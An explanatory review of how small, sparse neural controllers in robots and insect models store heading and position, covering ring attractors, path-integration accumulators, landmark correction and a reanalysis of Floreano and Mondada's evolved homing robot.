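# Spatial representations inside small, sparse neural controllers

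## What small neural controllers are and what counts as a spatial representation

A neural controller is a neural network that maps an agent's sensor readings, and often the network's own past state, to the agent's movements. The agent may be a wheeled robot, a drone, a car or a simulated animal. Small neural controllers have between a few and a few hundred units (artificial neurons). Engineers build them because they can run on cheap onboard chips, and biologists build them as models of insect and worm brains. They are also reputed to be easier to understand than large networks, since a person could in principle inspect every unit. Navigation is a good test of that reputation because an agent that finds its way around a room may have to keep track of its position and heading, and an experimenter can measure both from outside and compare them with the activity inside the network.

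### The loop and the update equation

A controller works in a loop. Sensors measure the world, the network turns the measurements into motor commands, the motors move the body, and the movement changes what the sensors measure next. *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, a mid-1990s paper by Floreano and Mondada, describes a very simple example. The robot was 55 mm across, with two wheels and twelve inputs: eight infrared proximity sensors, two light sensors, a sensor for the brightness of the floor, and a reading of the battery level. These fed five hidden units (units between the inputs and the outputs), which fed two motor units, one per wheel. About every 350 milliseconds, the network took new readings and set new wheel speeds. A motor unit output of 0.5 kept its wheel still, while 1 and 0 drove it at full speed in opposite directions.

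The hidden units in a simple recurrent network, one whose units feed back into each other, follow this rule:

h(t+1) = f(W h(t) + U s(t) + b)

Here t counts time steps, s(t) is the list of sensor readings at step t, and h(t), the hidden state, is the list of hidden unit activities at that step. U is a table of weights from sensors to hidden units. Its entry in row i and column j sets how strongly sensor j raises or lowers the input to unit i. W is the same kind of table for connections between hidden units. The list b holds one bias per unit, a constant added to that unit's total input. The nonlinear function f is applied to each unit's total separately. It is often the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The motor commands a(t) come from a second, simpler step, a(t) = g(V h(t) + c), with its own weights V, biases c and squashing function g.

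For the five-unit robot, U has 60 entries, b has 5, V has 10 and c has 2. If every hidden unit feeds back to all five, W has 25. That makes 102 numbers, which fit on a page.

W gives the network memory. If W is zero, the same readings always produce the same movement. Otherwise, h(t+1) carries traces of h(t) and earlier states, so a robot can respond differently to identical readings if it arrived by a different route. This matters for navigation because two stretches of bare wall give the same infrared readings. Anything the network retains about the robot's location beyond the current readings must be in the hidden state, or in the weights if they keep changing while the robot moves.

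Many controllers use a variant of this rule. Spiking networks have units that send all-or-nothing pulses, and continuous-time networks replace the step from t to t+1 with a differential equation. Others add terms. For example, *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a 32-unit heading module with the same basic form plus an input that carries the turning command.

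### Three things that "small and sparse" can mean

People who call a controller small and sparse may mean that it has few units, few connections, or few units active at once. Some controllers have only one or two of these properties.

A controller's neuron count depends on which parts of the system are included, and a very low count sometimes means that other parts did the hardest work. El Filali, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Spiking Neural Network Control of a Flapping-Wing Robot on Resource-Constrained Hardware*, steered a 26-gram robot butterfly with a recurrent layer of 130 neurons, on a microcontroller that costs about five dollars. That count excludes a separate network, with two layers of 150 neurons, that estimated the robot's tilt and turning rate from raw motion sensors. *Fully neuromorphic vision and control for autonomous drone flight* (2023) describes an earlier 35-neuron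 controller for landing a drone. That system used conventional computer vision, and an external motion-capture system with ordinary control algorithms handled the drone's sideways position.

Connection sparsity is the share of possible connections between units that are absent. In *Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed to Learn Simple Robotic Control?*, Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2018) parked a real rover using a network of 11 neurons and 28 synapses. Its wiring pattern came from a touch reflex of the worm *C. elegans*. Later neural circuit policies (NCPs) develop the same idea. Eleven neurons allow 11 × 11 = 121 directed connections, counting self-connections, so 28 synapses leave about 77% absent, the figure the paper gives. Floreano and Mondada's network had an even smaller hidden layer, but it wasn't sparse because each layer connected fully to the next.

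Activity sparsity is the share of units that are silent at a given moment. *Emergent Control of Ant Learning Walks in a Mobile Robot* (Misiek, Philippides and colleagues, 2026) describes an outdoor robot whose visual memory has 20,000 "Kenyon cells", named after neurons in the mushroom body, a learning centre of the insect brain. Only 1% of them are active for any one view, so activity sparsity is 99%. Each cell also receives just five of the 100 visual inputs, so 95% of the possible input connections are absent. This memory is large, but the same robot smooths its estimate of the direction home with a ring of only eight neurons. Smaller memories can also have sparse activity. The memory layer in *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning* has 512 units and silences all but the 32 most active.

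Having few units, sparse connections and sparse activity each simplify analysis in a different way. A small network has fewer units to inspect. Missing connections rule out direct influence between the units they would have linked. Sparse activity limits how many units take part at one moment, but a different 200 Kenyon cells may respond to the next view, so an observer could have thousands to examine over a long walk.

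### Heading, position and landmarks in one room

In this example, a robot stands in a room four metres square. The origin is the south-west corner, with x running east and y running north. The robot is at (1, 1) and faces east, and a lamp stands at (1, 3).

The robot's heading is the direction its body faces, here east. Its position is the point (1, 1). Landmark information is anything about where a recognisable object or scene lies, including the lamp's distance, direction or apparent size. Cartwright and Collett's snapshot model of honeybee homing, as described in *Direct learning of home vector direction for insect-inspired robot navigation* (2024), relies on only two kinds of landmark information, apparent size and relative bearing.

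All the coordinates above are allocentric, meaning that they refer to a frame fixed to the world. An egocentric description starts from the robot's own body: the lamp is two metres away, directly to the left. Now let the robot turn on the spot until it faces north. Its position has not changed, and neither have the lamp's coordinates, but the lamp is now straight ahead. Heading connects the two frames:

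allocentric direction of the lamp = heading + egocentric direction of the lamp

If angles run anticlockwise from east, the sum is 0° + 90° before the turn and 90° + 0° after it, so both give 90°, or north. Misiek and colleagues use this conversion on their robot. The visual memory produces the nest's direction relative to the body, and the controller adds the current heading before storing the result, because a direction stored relative to the body would be out of date as soon as the robot turned.

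An agent can also work out its position from its own movements. If it travels a distance d at heading θ in one time step, x grows by d cos θ and y grows by d sin θ. Adding up these steps is called path integration, and it requires measures of distance and direction. It gives the agent a home vector, the distance and direction back to the start. Small errors also add up, but landmarks can correct the resulting drift. El Filali and colleagues trained their estimator on turning rate and left out absolute heading because a heading summed from gyroscope readings drifts over time.

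Most onboard sensors, except a compass, give egocentric readings. An allocentric position inside the network is therefore interesting, because the network must have computed it unless it received the position as an input. Hasani and colleagues gave their rover's network x, y and orientation as inputs, measured from the rover's starting point. Finding position among its 11 neurons would therefore not show whether such a circuit can work out a position for itself.

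### Place cells and head-direction cells

Much of the vocabulary for spatial units comes from neuroscience. A place cell, in the hippocampus of a rat or mouse, fires when the animal is in a particular place. A head-direction cell fires most when the head points in one preferred direction, wherever the animal is. *Continuous attractor dynamics in spatial navigation* (Chen, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reviews how the head-direction system works as a compass. Signals about the animal's own turning update it, and landmarks correct it when it drifts. Fruit flies have a comparable set of neurons, whose peak of activity shifts as the fly turns. Theorists often model such a compass as a ring attractor, a recurrent circuit whose stable activity patterns form a ring, with one pattern per heading.

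Researchers also call artificial units place cells or head-direction cells, usually based on a plot of a unit's activity against position or heading. Liu and Borisyuk (2023), in *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, do this for a simulated agent with 16 units per layer. Floreano and Mondada likened one of their five hidden units to both cell types but called the similarity only functional, because a rat's location is reflected in which cells fire, while their robot's location was reflected in how strongly a single unit was active. The name describes the shape of the plot, not how the unit comes to respond that way or whether the rest of the network uses the response.

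### Decodable, used, and map-like

Liu and Borisyuk also formally define a representation as a function that takes the current observation and the hidden state and returns a list of numbers, or features, for later computation. This definition is fine as mathematics, but it is so permissive that every layer of every controller qualifies. The arguments over spatial representation are mostly about three more specific claims, which differ a good deal in strength.

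The weakest claim is that position can be decoded from the hidden state. To test this, a researcher records the hidden state h(t) and the true position p(t) over many steps, fits a formula such as p(t) ≈ D h(t) + e, where D and e are the fitted parameters, and checks its predictions on steps not used in the fit. Accurate predictions show that the hidden state contains information about position, but this may be only because the sensors already reveal the position and the hidden units pass the readings along.

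A stronger claim is that the network uses the position. If it does, altering the part of the hidden state that carries position should alter the movement in a matching way. For example, shifting the stored position a metre east, with everything else unchanged, should make a robot heading home miss by about a metre to the west.

The strongest claim is that the network represents position as a map and computes with it. A map relates many places to one another, so an agent that has one should be able to head for a new goal, or take a shortcut over ground it has never crossed, without further training. A home vector gives only the way back to one place. Researchers have not agreed on when a collection of vectors becomes a map, and the question is open even for insects. *Neurorobots as a Means Toward Neuroethology and Explainable AI* cites a suggestion by Menzel and Greggers that honeybees navigate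 by a mental map, while other models account for much of insect homing without one.

Getting home, by itself, establishes none of the three. Put the robot's charger under the lamp and give the robot two light sensors, with readings l on the left and r on the right. Set the wheel speeds as follows, where v is a cruising speed and k a positive constant:

left wheel = v − k(l − r)

right wheel = v + k(l − r)

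When the left side is brighter, the right wheel runs faster and the robot turns left, toward the lamp at its charger. It climbs the light gradient with no hidden state. A decoder could still recover the robot's distance from the charger, because the sum of the left and right light readings, l + r, rises as the robot gets closer. But the robot doesn't use this distance, because its wheels respond only to the difference, l − r. If both readings rise by the same amount, the decoded distance shrinks but the steering doesn't change. If the lamp is moved away from the charger, the robot will drive to the lamp and miss the charger.

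Floreano and Mondada placed a light tower over their robot's charging area and reported that the robot used the light gradient to correct its course when its battery ran low. Showing that it also stored a position would require evidence beyond its successful returns.

Remembered views can guide an agent in place of the lamp. *A Model of Ant Route Navigation Driven by Scene Familiarity* (Baddeley, Graham and colleagues, 2012) starts from the fact that an ant faces the way it walks, so a familiar view also specifies a familiar direction of movement. The memory is egocentric, so a known spot looks unfamiliar to an insect facing the wrong way (*Opponent processes in visual memories*). The agent turns until the scene looks most familiar and then moves forward. Jesusanmi, Azevedo Amin and colleagues (2024) put this method on a robot car in *Investigating visual navigation using spiking neural network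 models of the insect mushroom bodies*. Such an agent stores a lot of landmark information but not its position. Misiek and colleagues built a robot that can home using either its path-integration vector alone or learned views alone. A spectator watching it head back to the nest could not easily tell which mode it was using.

Different claims therefore need different evidence. Decoders and activity maps, which plot one unit's activity against position or heading, can show that a quantity is present in the network if they reveal more about it than the raw sensor readings would. To show that the network uses the quantity, an experimenter has to intervene by changing a unit, a connection or the hidden state and watching the behaviour. Even then, silencing a unit with mixed selectivity, such as one that responds to both position and battery level, can disturb several things at once. Support for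 a map requires both interventions and tests with new goals, blocked paths and missing landmarks. Analysing how the hidden state changes as the agent moves helps to explain how the map would work. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in a stated set, can establish that a robot never hits a wall, but this doesn't settle whether the robot has any record of where the wall is.

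## How few units can store a heading or a position

A heading is the easiest spatial quantity to store because it is a single angle. Four units are enough to express one. Suppose each unit is most active at its preferred heading, and the four preferred headings are 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, measured anticlockwise from east. Each unit's activity is the cosine of the angle between the agent's heading and the unit's preferred heading, or zero if the cosine is negative. At a heading of 30°, the four activities are 0.87, 0.5, 0 and 0.

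Subtracting the west unit's activity from the east unit's gives 0.87, and subtracting the south unit's from the north unit's gives 0.5. The heading is the angle whose tangent is 0.5/0.87, which is 30°. This works for every heading, including those between the units' preferred headings, because the balance between the two active units changes smoothly as the agent turns.

But this scheme works only while a compass drives the units. Without a compass, an agent needs a network that maintains the activity pattern by itself and shifts it by the right amount whenever the agent turns. Until recently, theorists mostly assumed that doing this accurately takes many units.

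### How a ring attractor holds and turns a heading

The usual design is the ring attractor, in which units are arranged in a circle in order of preferred heading. The circle describes only the connections between units, which could be physically located anywhere. Each unit excites its neighbours, whose preferred headings are similar to its own, and broadly inhibits the others to stop activity from spreading around the whole circle. This produces a single bump of activity, centred on the stored heading. The bump persists after the input that created it has gone because the units inside it sustain one another's activity and suppress the rest.

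In the standard scheme for moving the bump when the agent turns, two further sets of units copy the bump and send it back to the ring slightly displaced, one set clockwise and the other anticlockwise. Their effects cancel while the agent goes straight. When it turns left, the anticlockwise set becomes more active, so the ring gets more excitation just ahead of the bump and less behind it, and the bump moves anticlockwise. If the bump moves at the agent's turning rate, its position represents the sum of the agent's turns, and therefore its heading.

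Fruit flies have a circuit much like this. Their "compass" neurons lie in a doughnut-shaped part of the brain called the ellipsoid body, and two populations of "shift" neurons combine heading with turning speed and project back onto them. According to *A Neurocomputational Model of Goal-Directed Navigation in Insect-Inspired Artificial Agents*, Seelig and Jayaraman's recordings showed that the peak of activity moves across 16 columns of this circuit and lasts several seconds in the dark.

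### Why a small ring should get stuck

Sixteen columns looked like too few to represent heading continuously. Theorists describe a ring attractor using an energy landscape, which assigns an energy to each of the network's possible activity patterns. The network always moves towards patterns with lower energy. With infinitely many units, the bump of activity that represents heading has the same energy at every position, so it can rest at any heading and the slightest turning signal moves it. With six units, a bump centred on a unit has a different shape from a bump centred between two units, and one of these arrangements normally has the lower energy. The landscape then has six minima, 60° apart, and the bump drifts to the nearest one.

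A ring like that makes three kinds of error. Its stored heading drifts to one of a few fixed values when the agent stops. Slow turns don't register, because the turning signal is too weak to move the bump of activity out of its dip. During faster turns the bump moves unevenly, so the ring overestimates some parts of the turn and underestimates others.

Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, looked for these errors in real flies. They held ten flies by the head under a microscope and recorded calcium signals from the compass neurons while the flies walked in darkness on a ball floating on air. Each fly completed five 20-minute trials. Whenever a fly stood still for more than 300 milliseconds, they compared the bump's position at the start and end of the stop. The differences clustered around zero, with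 no sign of drift toward 8 or 16 favoured positions. In several flies, the bump also followed turns equally well at all headings.

This is evidence about the flies' best performance, and accuracy varied between animals. The method is also imperfect because the calcium indicator is slow and the ball weighs more than the fly. But the errors that theory predicted for such a small ring were not apparent, so it was worth asking whether the theory was right.

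### The connection strengths that make a small ring continuous

Noorman and colleagues analysed a ring of N units with evenly spaced preferred headings θ_j. The total input h_j to unit j changes according to

τ dh_j/dt = −h_j + (1/N) Σ_k [J_I + J_E cos(θ_j − θ_k) + v sin(θ_j − θ_k)] φ(h_k) + c

The sum runs over all units k. The time constant τ sets how fast a unit responds, and c is a constant input that every unit receives. J_I is negative and supplies the broad inhibition. J_E sets the strength of the local excitation, although its cosine also makes opposite units inhibit each other. The term with the turning speed v takes the place of the shift neurons. The function φ is threshold-linear, so it returns h_k if positive and zero otherwise.

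The threshold is what makes the problem solvable. As long as the same units stay active, the equation is linear, and ordinary algebra gives the answer. Take four units and no turning, and suppose that only the units for 0° and 90° are active, with inputs h_1 and h_2. Subtracting one equation from the other removes c and J_I and leaves

τ d(h_1 − h_2)/dt = (J_E/4 − 1)(h_1 − h_2)

If J_E is less than 4, the difference shrinks to zero and the bump moves to 45°. If J_E is more than 4, the difference grows until only one unit is active, and the bump ends up at 0° or 90°. If J_E is exactly 4, the difference stays constant, while the sum of h_1 and h_2 still settles to a fixed value. The bump therefore keeps its size, and every heading from 0° to 90° is stable. A heading of 30° persists as two activities in the ratio 0.87 to 0.5, as in the compass-driven example.

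The bump must also be able to pass from one quarter-circle to the next. With J_E = 4, the inputs to the 180° and 270° units settle at −h_1 and −h_2, so both units are silent. As the bump moves back toward 0°, h_2 falls to zero and the input to the 270° unit rises to zero, so the 90° unit turns off just as the 270° unit can turn on. The quarter-circle between 0° and 90° therefore joins the one between 270° and 0° without a gap, and the four quarters make a complete ring.

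For larger rings, Noorman and colleagues derived the general condition. If n units are active at a time, the right strength satisfies

1/J_E = 1/4 + (1/2N) [m + sin(2πm/N)/sin(2π/N)], where m = n − N/2

and n can be any whole number from 2 to N − 2. A ring of N units thus has N − 3 good values of J_E. For four units there is only one, which is 4. For six units there are three: 12 with two units active, 4 with three, and 2.4 with four. At any of these values the energy landscape is flat at every heading. In their simulations of six units, the tuned rings followed even slow turning signals smoothly and held the heading when the signal stopped.

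A network whose connection strengths follow a cosine needs at least four units to store a heading. Noorman and colleagues argue that three units could work in principle, because two units are enough for a continuous stretch of headings and three such stretches could cover the full circle. In simulations, they also found good settings for an eight-unit ring with a smooth activation function and for a 16-unit network that stored two angles at once. Networks without a sharp activation threshold need precise tuning of both inhibition and excitation.

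### What a small ring pays for its accuracy

In the four-unit ring, J_E must be exactly 4, and even a small error makes the stored heading drift. Suppose the excitation is 10% too weak, so that J_E = 3.6, and τ is 0.1 seconds, the value that Noorman and colleagues used. The difference between the two active units then shrinks by 63% every second. A stored heading of 30° becomes 39° after one second and continues to drift toward 45°.

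Slow turns also cause errors. For a six-unit ring with J_E = 3, which lies between two of the good values, approximate formulas show that the bump never leaves its dip if the agent turns more slowly than 37.5° per second. At twice that speed, the bump travels all the way round the ring, but it moves three times as fast at some headings as at others.

Larger rings tolerate more mistuning and more noise. For a given J_E, the range of settings that keeps drift below a chosen limit widens in proportion to N. Larger rings also have more good values, so the total range of acceptable settings grows at least with the square of N. Noorman and colleagues added random noise to perfectly tuned rings in 10,000 simulations of 20 seconds each. The bump wandered, and the variance of its error grew steadily with time. Resistance to this wandering increased linearly with the number of units. For a ring of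 fixed size, stronger excitation narrowed the bump and reduced the effects of both noise and mistuning.

The old intuition that accuracy requires many neurons was partly right. A small ring can be as accurate as a large one under perfect conditions, but it has less room for error. Random differences between connections also make large rings less accurate, by putting dips in their energy landscape. Nobody knows whether the fly relies on this kind of fine-tuning. The recorded bumps drifted less than the model predicts, and Noorman and colleagues suggest that properties of individual neurons, which their equation leaves out, may explain the difference.

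Kulkarni, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the cost of network computations to unpack structure—function relationships*, studied a 25-unit version of the same model and asked which changes in activity are easiest to produce. They measured the difficulty of a change as the squared strength of the input needed to produce it, added up over time. They added random noise to the connections, found a stable bump, and calculated the difficulty of pushing the activity in each possible direction. Moving the bump round the ring without changing its shape was far easier than pushing the activity in any other direction. The easiest way to move it was to raise the input ahead of the bump and lower it behind, as the fly's shift neurons also appear to do during a turn.

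A ring attractor's bump moves easily almost by definition, because a flat valley floor offers no resistance. The pattern of input is more informative, since nobody built it into the ring's connections. Both results come from a linear approximation around a single bump. The approximation assumes small changes, but Kulkarni and colleagues applied it to a large rotation of five units, or 72°. Their calculation also gives every unit its own independent input. Still, it helps explain the sensitivity to noise, because random disturbances, like turning signals, easily move the bump around the ring.

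### From a heading to a position

Once a controller has a heading, it needs only a few more units to store position. Each of the four cosine units can feed an accumulator, a unit that keeps a running total of the agent's speed multiplied by the cosine unit's activity. While the agent walks 3 m east, only the east unit is active, with activity 1, and its accumulator rises to 3. Walking another 4 m north brings the north accumulator to 4, while the west and south accumulators stay at 0. Subtracting the west total from the east and the south total from the north places the agent 3 m east and 4 m north of home. The home vector is therefore √(3² + 4²) = 5 m long and points toward 233°, roughly south-west.

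A straight walk of 5 m at a heading of 53° would have left the same totals, so the accumulators store the agent's position but not its path. On the way back at 233°, the west unit has activity 0.6 and the south unit 0.8. After 5 m, the east and west totals are both 3 and the north and south totals are both 4, so they cancel and the agent is home.

The bee circuit of Stone, Webb and colleagues (2017), in *An anatomically constrained model for path integration in the bee brain*, works on this principle with more cells. Le Moël, Stone and colleagues (2019), in *The Central Complex as a Potential Substrate for Vector Based Navigation*, set out its equations. Eight compass cells, with preferred headings 45° apart, inhibit one another in a ring-like pattern. They receive a compass signal, of the kind that a bee gets from polarised skylight, so the ring smooths a heading that is continually available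 and doesn't have to hold one alone. Two speed cells respond to the flow of the scene past the eyes. Sixteen accumulator cells, two for each direction, combine the two kinds of signal. At every time step, each accumulator's value I changes by the rule

I(t) = I(t−1) + 0.0025 × (speed signal − compass activity − 0.1)

Because the compass activity has a minus sign, an accumulator increases most when the bee flies away from its compass cell's direction. The peak across the accumulators therefore points toward home, whereas in the four-unit example it points away from home. The values form a sine wave around the circuit. The position of its peak gives the direction of home, and its height gives the distance. *A decentralised neural model explaining optimal integration of navigational strategies in insects*, which reuses the same accumulators, compares them to "directionally locked odometers".

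Steering cells then compare this wave with the current heading, using connections shifted to the left and to the right, and turn the simulated bee whichever way improves the match. The wave flattens as the bee nears home. Once it is flat, the steering signal has no preferred direction, and the bee circles in what looks like a search, although no part of the circuit specifies this behavior.

Le Moël and colleagues added one memory cell for each feeding site. When the bee finds food, the cell's 16 output connections take on the current accumulator values, and on a later trip the cell subtracts them from the accumulators' output. In the four-unit example, suppose the food is 3 m east and 4 m north of home, so the memory is 3, 4, 0, 0. An agent that has since wandered to 3 m due east of home has accumulators at 3, 0, 0, 0. The difference places the food 4 m to the north, and the agent can go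 straight there along a line it has never travelled. The memory cells are hypothetical, and Le Moël and colleagues don't match them to any known neuron. But the example matters for the argument over maps because subtracting two stored vectors is enough to produce a novel shortcut.

The weak point of all these circuits is the accumulator. In the bee equation, each cell carries its previous value forward perfectly, apart from a small constant subtracted at every step. The constant is the same for all cells, so the differences between them survive unless a cell reaches the floor of 0 or the ceiling of 1. The hidden units of an ordinary recurrent controller are not guaranteed to hold their values this well. If a unit keeps its value only through a connection to itself, and the weight of that connection is 0.99 instead of 1, the unit loses 1% per step and has 37% left after 100 steps, or 35 seconds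 at the 350-millisecond step of Floreano and Mondada's robot. This distorts the stored direction as well as the distance, because the older legs of the journey fade more than the recent ones. Holding a position therefore needs the same sort of exact tuning as holding a heading.

*A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* distinguishes models that store the home vector in an allocentric frame, as here, from egocentric models, which must rotate the whole vector at every turn.

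### Correcting the heading with a landmark

Errors in the heading cause errors in the position. If the heading error stays constant for the whole trip, the agent still gets back to its starting point, because it sets its return course by the same faulty compass. But an error that changes during the trip makes the agent miss. In the example above, a 5° slip just as the agent turns for home leaves it about 44 cm from the starting point at the end of its 5 m walk.

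A landmark can correct such slips if the network learns which heading goes with which view. Take the robot from the earlier example, which stands at (1, 1) facing east with a lamp on its left. A visual unit that responds to a light on the left is active at the same time as the ring's units for east. Hebbian learning, which changes a connection according to whether the units at its two ends are active together, can link them. Robinson, Norman-Tenazas and colleagues (2022), in *Online learning for orientation estimation during translation in an insect ring attractor*, used this rule for the connection w from a visual neuron to a compass neuron:

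Δw = η r (a c + b − w)

Here r is the visual neuron's activity, c the compass neuron's recent activity, η the learning rate, and a and b constants. The connections are inhibitory, so w is never above zero. When the visual neuron is active, w moves toward a c + b; when it is silent, r is 0 and w does not change. With a = 1 and b = −1, for example, w moves toward 0 for a fully active compass neuron and toward −1 for a silent one. After a while, seeing the lamp on the left inhibits every compass neuron except those for east. Suppose the bump later drifts to 20° while the robot is facing east (0°) at the same spot. The lamp's connections now inhibit the side of the bump farther from 0° and release the side nearer to it, so the bump moves back toward 0°. The ring's own connections do not change. Chen and colleagues describe the landmark as an external force on the bump.

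Robinson and colleagues' model has 141 neurons, including 18 compass neurons, wired according to the fly's known cell types. Across 50 simulated runs in which the agent rotated on the spot, the heading drifted less with this learning than with turning signals alone. Keeping the heading accurate is harder when the agent moves through a room. If the robot rolls one metre east to (2, 1), still facing east, the lamp's bearing changes from 90° to 117° left, and the associations learned at (1, 1) would pull the heading 27° off. The bearing of a tower 200 m away would change by only 0.3°. Robinson and colleagues designed the model with this problem in mind and also tried it on measurements from a robot.

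The scheme is somewhat circular, because the connections are trained on the same heading that the landmark corrects. While the bump is in the wrong place, the learning rule starts to associate the lamp with the wrong heading. If the correction doesn't act faster than the learning, the error becomes permanent.

The spiking model in *Estimating orientation in natural scenes* (Stentiford, Knight and colleagues, 2024) has 16 compass cells and 68 visual cells with broad, blurry fields of view like those of a fly. After two turns in front of a single bright bar, it could track a third turn from visual input alone, with the turning signal switched off. It also kept track of its heading in videos of outdoor scenes with moving leaves and people walking past. The researchers then showed it two identical bars on opposite sides. The ring kept a single bump of activity, but its connections came to associate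 both bars with headings. When a single bar returned, the model sometimes kept the original heading and sometimes adopted the opposite one.

In the same model, a turning signal below a certain strength doesn't move the bump at all, which is one symptom of a mistuned ring. The firing threshold of the spiking cells, rather than dips in the energy landscape, may cause part of this. The model still holds its heading well with visual input, so a controller with good landmarks may not need the exact tuning that Noorman and colleagues worked out. That tuning matters mainly in the dark or in featureless surroundings.

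### Designed circuits and learned ones

None of these rings was produced by training. Noorman and colleagues solved for the connection strengths in their ring, Stone and colleagues took the wiring of theirs from bee anatomy, and Stentiford and colleagues chose weights that gave a balanced ring. Robinson and colleagues let the visual connections learn but fixed all the others in advance. Together the models show that four units can hold a heading and that a few more can hold a position, but not that a learning algorithm would ever arrive at such a circuit.

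Training may not reliably find a four-unit ring that works. Such a ring needs one exact strength of excitation, and its connections must already have the right pattern. Training also rewards only the agent's behaviour. If the task lasts ten seconds, a ring that drifts slowly may score as well as a perfect one, and if a lamp is always in view, the agent may not need to store a heading at all. Larger networks have more settings that work, which should make one easier to find, but Noorman and colleagues counted settings within one family of hand-designed rings and did not study how learning would search among them.

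Kulkarni and colleagues studied training in 64-unit networks that learned simple decisions. As the networks learned, some changes in activity became easier to produce and others harder, so training can give a network easy directions of change that it didn't start with. However, none of the five tasks involved navigation, and an easy direction of change is much less than a ring. Better evidence has to come from networks trained to add up their own turns and from controllers evolved to find their way home, with no ring built in beforehand.

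## Evolved robots and simulated animals with a handful of units

A genetic algorithm can produce a controller without anyone deciding how it should store a place or a heading. The algorithm starts with a population of networks with random weights, lets each one drive the robot for a while, and scores the result with a fitness function. It makes more copies of high-scoring networks for the next generation, then swaps stretches of weights between some of the copies and makes small random changes. In an experiment published in 1996, Floreano and Mondada used this procedure on a physical robot and then recorded the activity of every unit in the best network.

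### Ten days in a dark room

The robot drove around a walled arena measuring 40 by 45 cm. The only light in the room came from a 25 cm tower of small lamps in one corner. The charger was a black patch of floor under the tower, reaching about 8 cm from the corner. The researchers simulated the battery, because recharging a real one would have stretched the experiment from ten days to about six years. A full charge lasted 50 steps, or about 20 seconds, and driving onto the black patch restored it at once.

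At each step, the robot earned

fitness = V(1 − i)

where V is the average speed of the two wheels and i is the reading of the most active proximity sensor, both between 0 and 1. This rewards driving fast and staying away from walls. It contains no term for the charger, and steps on the black patch earned nothing. A robot could have collected a reasonable score by spinning in the open until its battery ran out. But one that recharged could keep going for up to 150 steps, so finding the charger could roughly triple its total.

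Evolution ran for 240 generations of 100 networks each. The best robot of the last generation crossed the arena in nearly straight lines and turned right whenever it met a wall. It usually made three or four turns before heading for the charger. It arrived with about a tenth of its charge left, enough for five more steps, and stayed at the charger only long enough to turn around. It missed the charger from a few starting positions, mostly by a few millimetres, but could reach it from the same positions if it was already moving.

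### What the five units did

For the analysis, Floreano and Mondada fitted the robot with a "helmet" that calculated the robot's position from a laser signal. Every 380 milliseconds they recorded this position and the values of the sensors, the motors and the five hidden units, which they labelled v_h0 to v_h4.

Units v_h0 and v_h2 were highly active except near walls, so they probably handled straight driving and obstacle avoidance. The activity of v_h1 changed briefly after each turn. Unit v_h4 stayed at a low, constant level except during the two steps after a turn. When the battery ran low, v_h4's activity climbed until the robot reached the charger, and v_h3's activity also rose slightly.

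Floreano and Mondada then started the robot from four places equally far from the charger. With a full battery it avoided the charger, and with 12% of its charge left it drove straight there. In another test, with the lamps off, the robot still crossed the arena and turned at the walls, on more curved paths, but it spent its last 18 steps circling in the middle. They interpreted the circling as a search for the missing light, and concluded that the robot normally starts planning its return at about a third of full charge.

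They also cut all the recurrent connections, and the robot could no longer navigate properly. This shows that the recurrent signals mattered, but the test is crude. Cutting a connection removes its average contribution as well as its changes over time, which may have pushed every hidden unit outside its normal working range. A robot might fail for that reason even if it didn't need memory.

### The map in unit v_h4

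The best-known result came from a less disruptive manipulation, in which the researchers replaced the recurrent signals with their average values. They placed the robot at regularly spaced points and took one reading of each hidden unit at each point. They did this in four conditions, combining a full or low battery with the robot facing the light or the opposite corner.

The activity of v_h4 formed maps of the arena, with similar values at neighbouring places. When the robot faced away from the light, the contours were regular and lined up with the charger. When it faced the light, the pattern was completely different, but the charger was still recognisable, with a gate-like shape in front of it where the robot usually entered. Battery level made little difference to either map.

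So v_h4 seemed to have two functions. The map appeared only when the recurrent signals were clamped to their averages, and the battery signal only when the robot drove freely. Floreano and Mondada argued that each measurement obscured the unit's other function. They concluded that the robot's behaviour relied on an internal representation of the environment and so could not be explained purely as reactions to stimuli.

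The update equation allows a check on this reading. With the recurrent signals clamped, the activity of v_h4 is

h₄ = f(U₄₁s₁ + U₄₂s₂ + … + U₄,₁₂s₁₂ + constant)

where s₁ to s₁₂ are the current sensor readings and U₄₁ to U₄,₁₂ their weights. Nothing from the past enters this formula except a fixed constant. Because f always rises with its input, the contour lines of the map are simply lines along which the weighted sum of the readings stays the same. The map therefore cannot show a stored position.

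The sensors can account for the map's shape. The proximity sensors reach only 4 to 5 cm, so when the robot is in the middle of the arena and facing a fixed direction, the two light sensors give almost the only readings that vary with place. Near the walls the proximity sensors add their own pattern, and the floor sensor marks the charger. Turning the robot around changes how much light reaches each side, which would change the map even if the robot stored no heading. Floreano and Mondada mention similar patterns in simulated agents that Treves, Miglino and Parisi had evolved in 1992. Those agents had feed-forward networks, which have no recurrent connections and so no hidden state for storing information.

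In the clamped maps, changing the battery level adds the same amount to v_h4's weighted sum at every point. The maps at full and low battery were much alike, so the battery sensor's direct effect on v_h4 must have been small. The rise in the unit's activity during free running must then have come mostly through the recurrent connections or from brighter light near the tower. Brighter light can't be the whole explanation, because Floreano and Mondada report that the battery signal also appeared with the lamps off. The unit therefore had a double role in a limited sense, responding to battery level through the network's recent activity and to place through the current sensors.

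Could the robot still have used a stored position while driving? Its behaviour doesn't require one. Take the lamp-following rule from the earlier example and let the battery level b set the strength and sign of the turn:

left wheel = v − k(b)(l − r)

right wheel = v + k(b)(l − r)

If k(b) is positive at low charge and negative at high charge, the robot approaches the lamp when it needs to recharge and avoids it otherwise. In darkness l − r is zero, so nothing corrects any existing bend in the robot's path, and if the bend is steady, the robot moves in a circle.

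The lights-off test is evidence against a stored position, because a robot that had one should have driven at least roughly toward the charger, and this one circled. The evidence isn't conclusive, since the lamps were off for the whole run and a robot that uses the light to set its position estimate couldn't have done so. Switching the lamps off halfway through a return would be a fairer test.

The free runs offer some support for memory, because the robot could reach the charger from a spot where it failed when starting from rest. Its recent history therefore affected its path, but the memory involved could be as simple as a trace of the last turn. Floreano and Mondada also disconnected the motors while leaving the recurrent signals on. All five units then cycled through activity unrelated to position, orientation or battery level. A stationary robot with a stored position should have kept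 it, although the network had not evolved under conditions where its commands failed to move the wheels.

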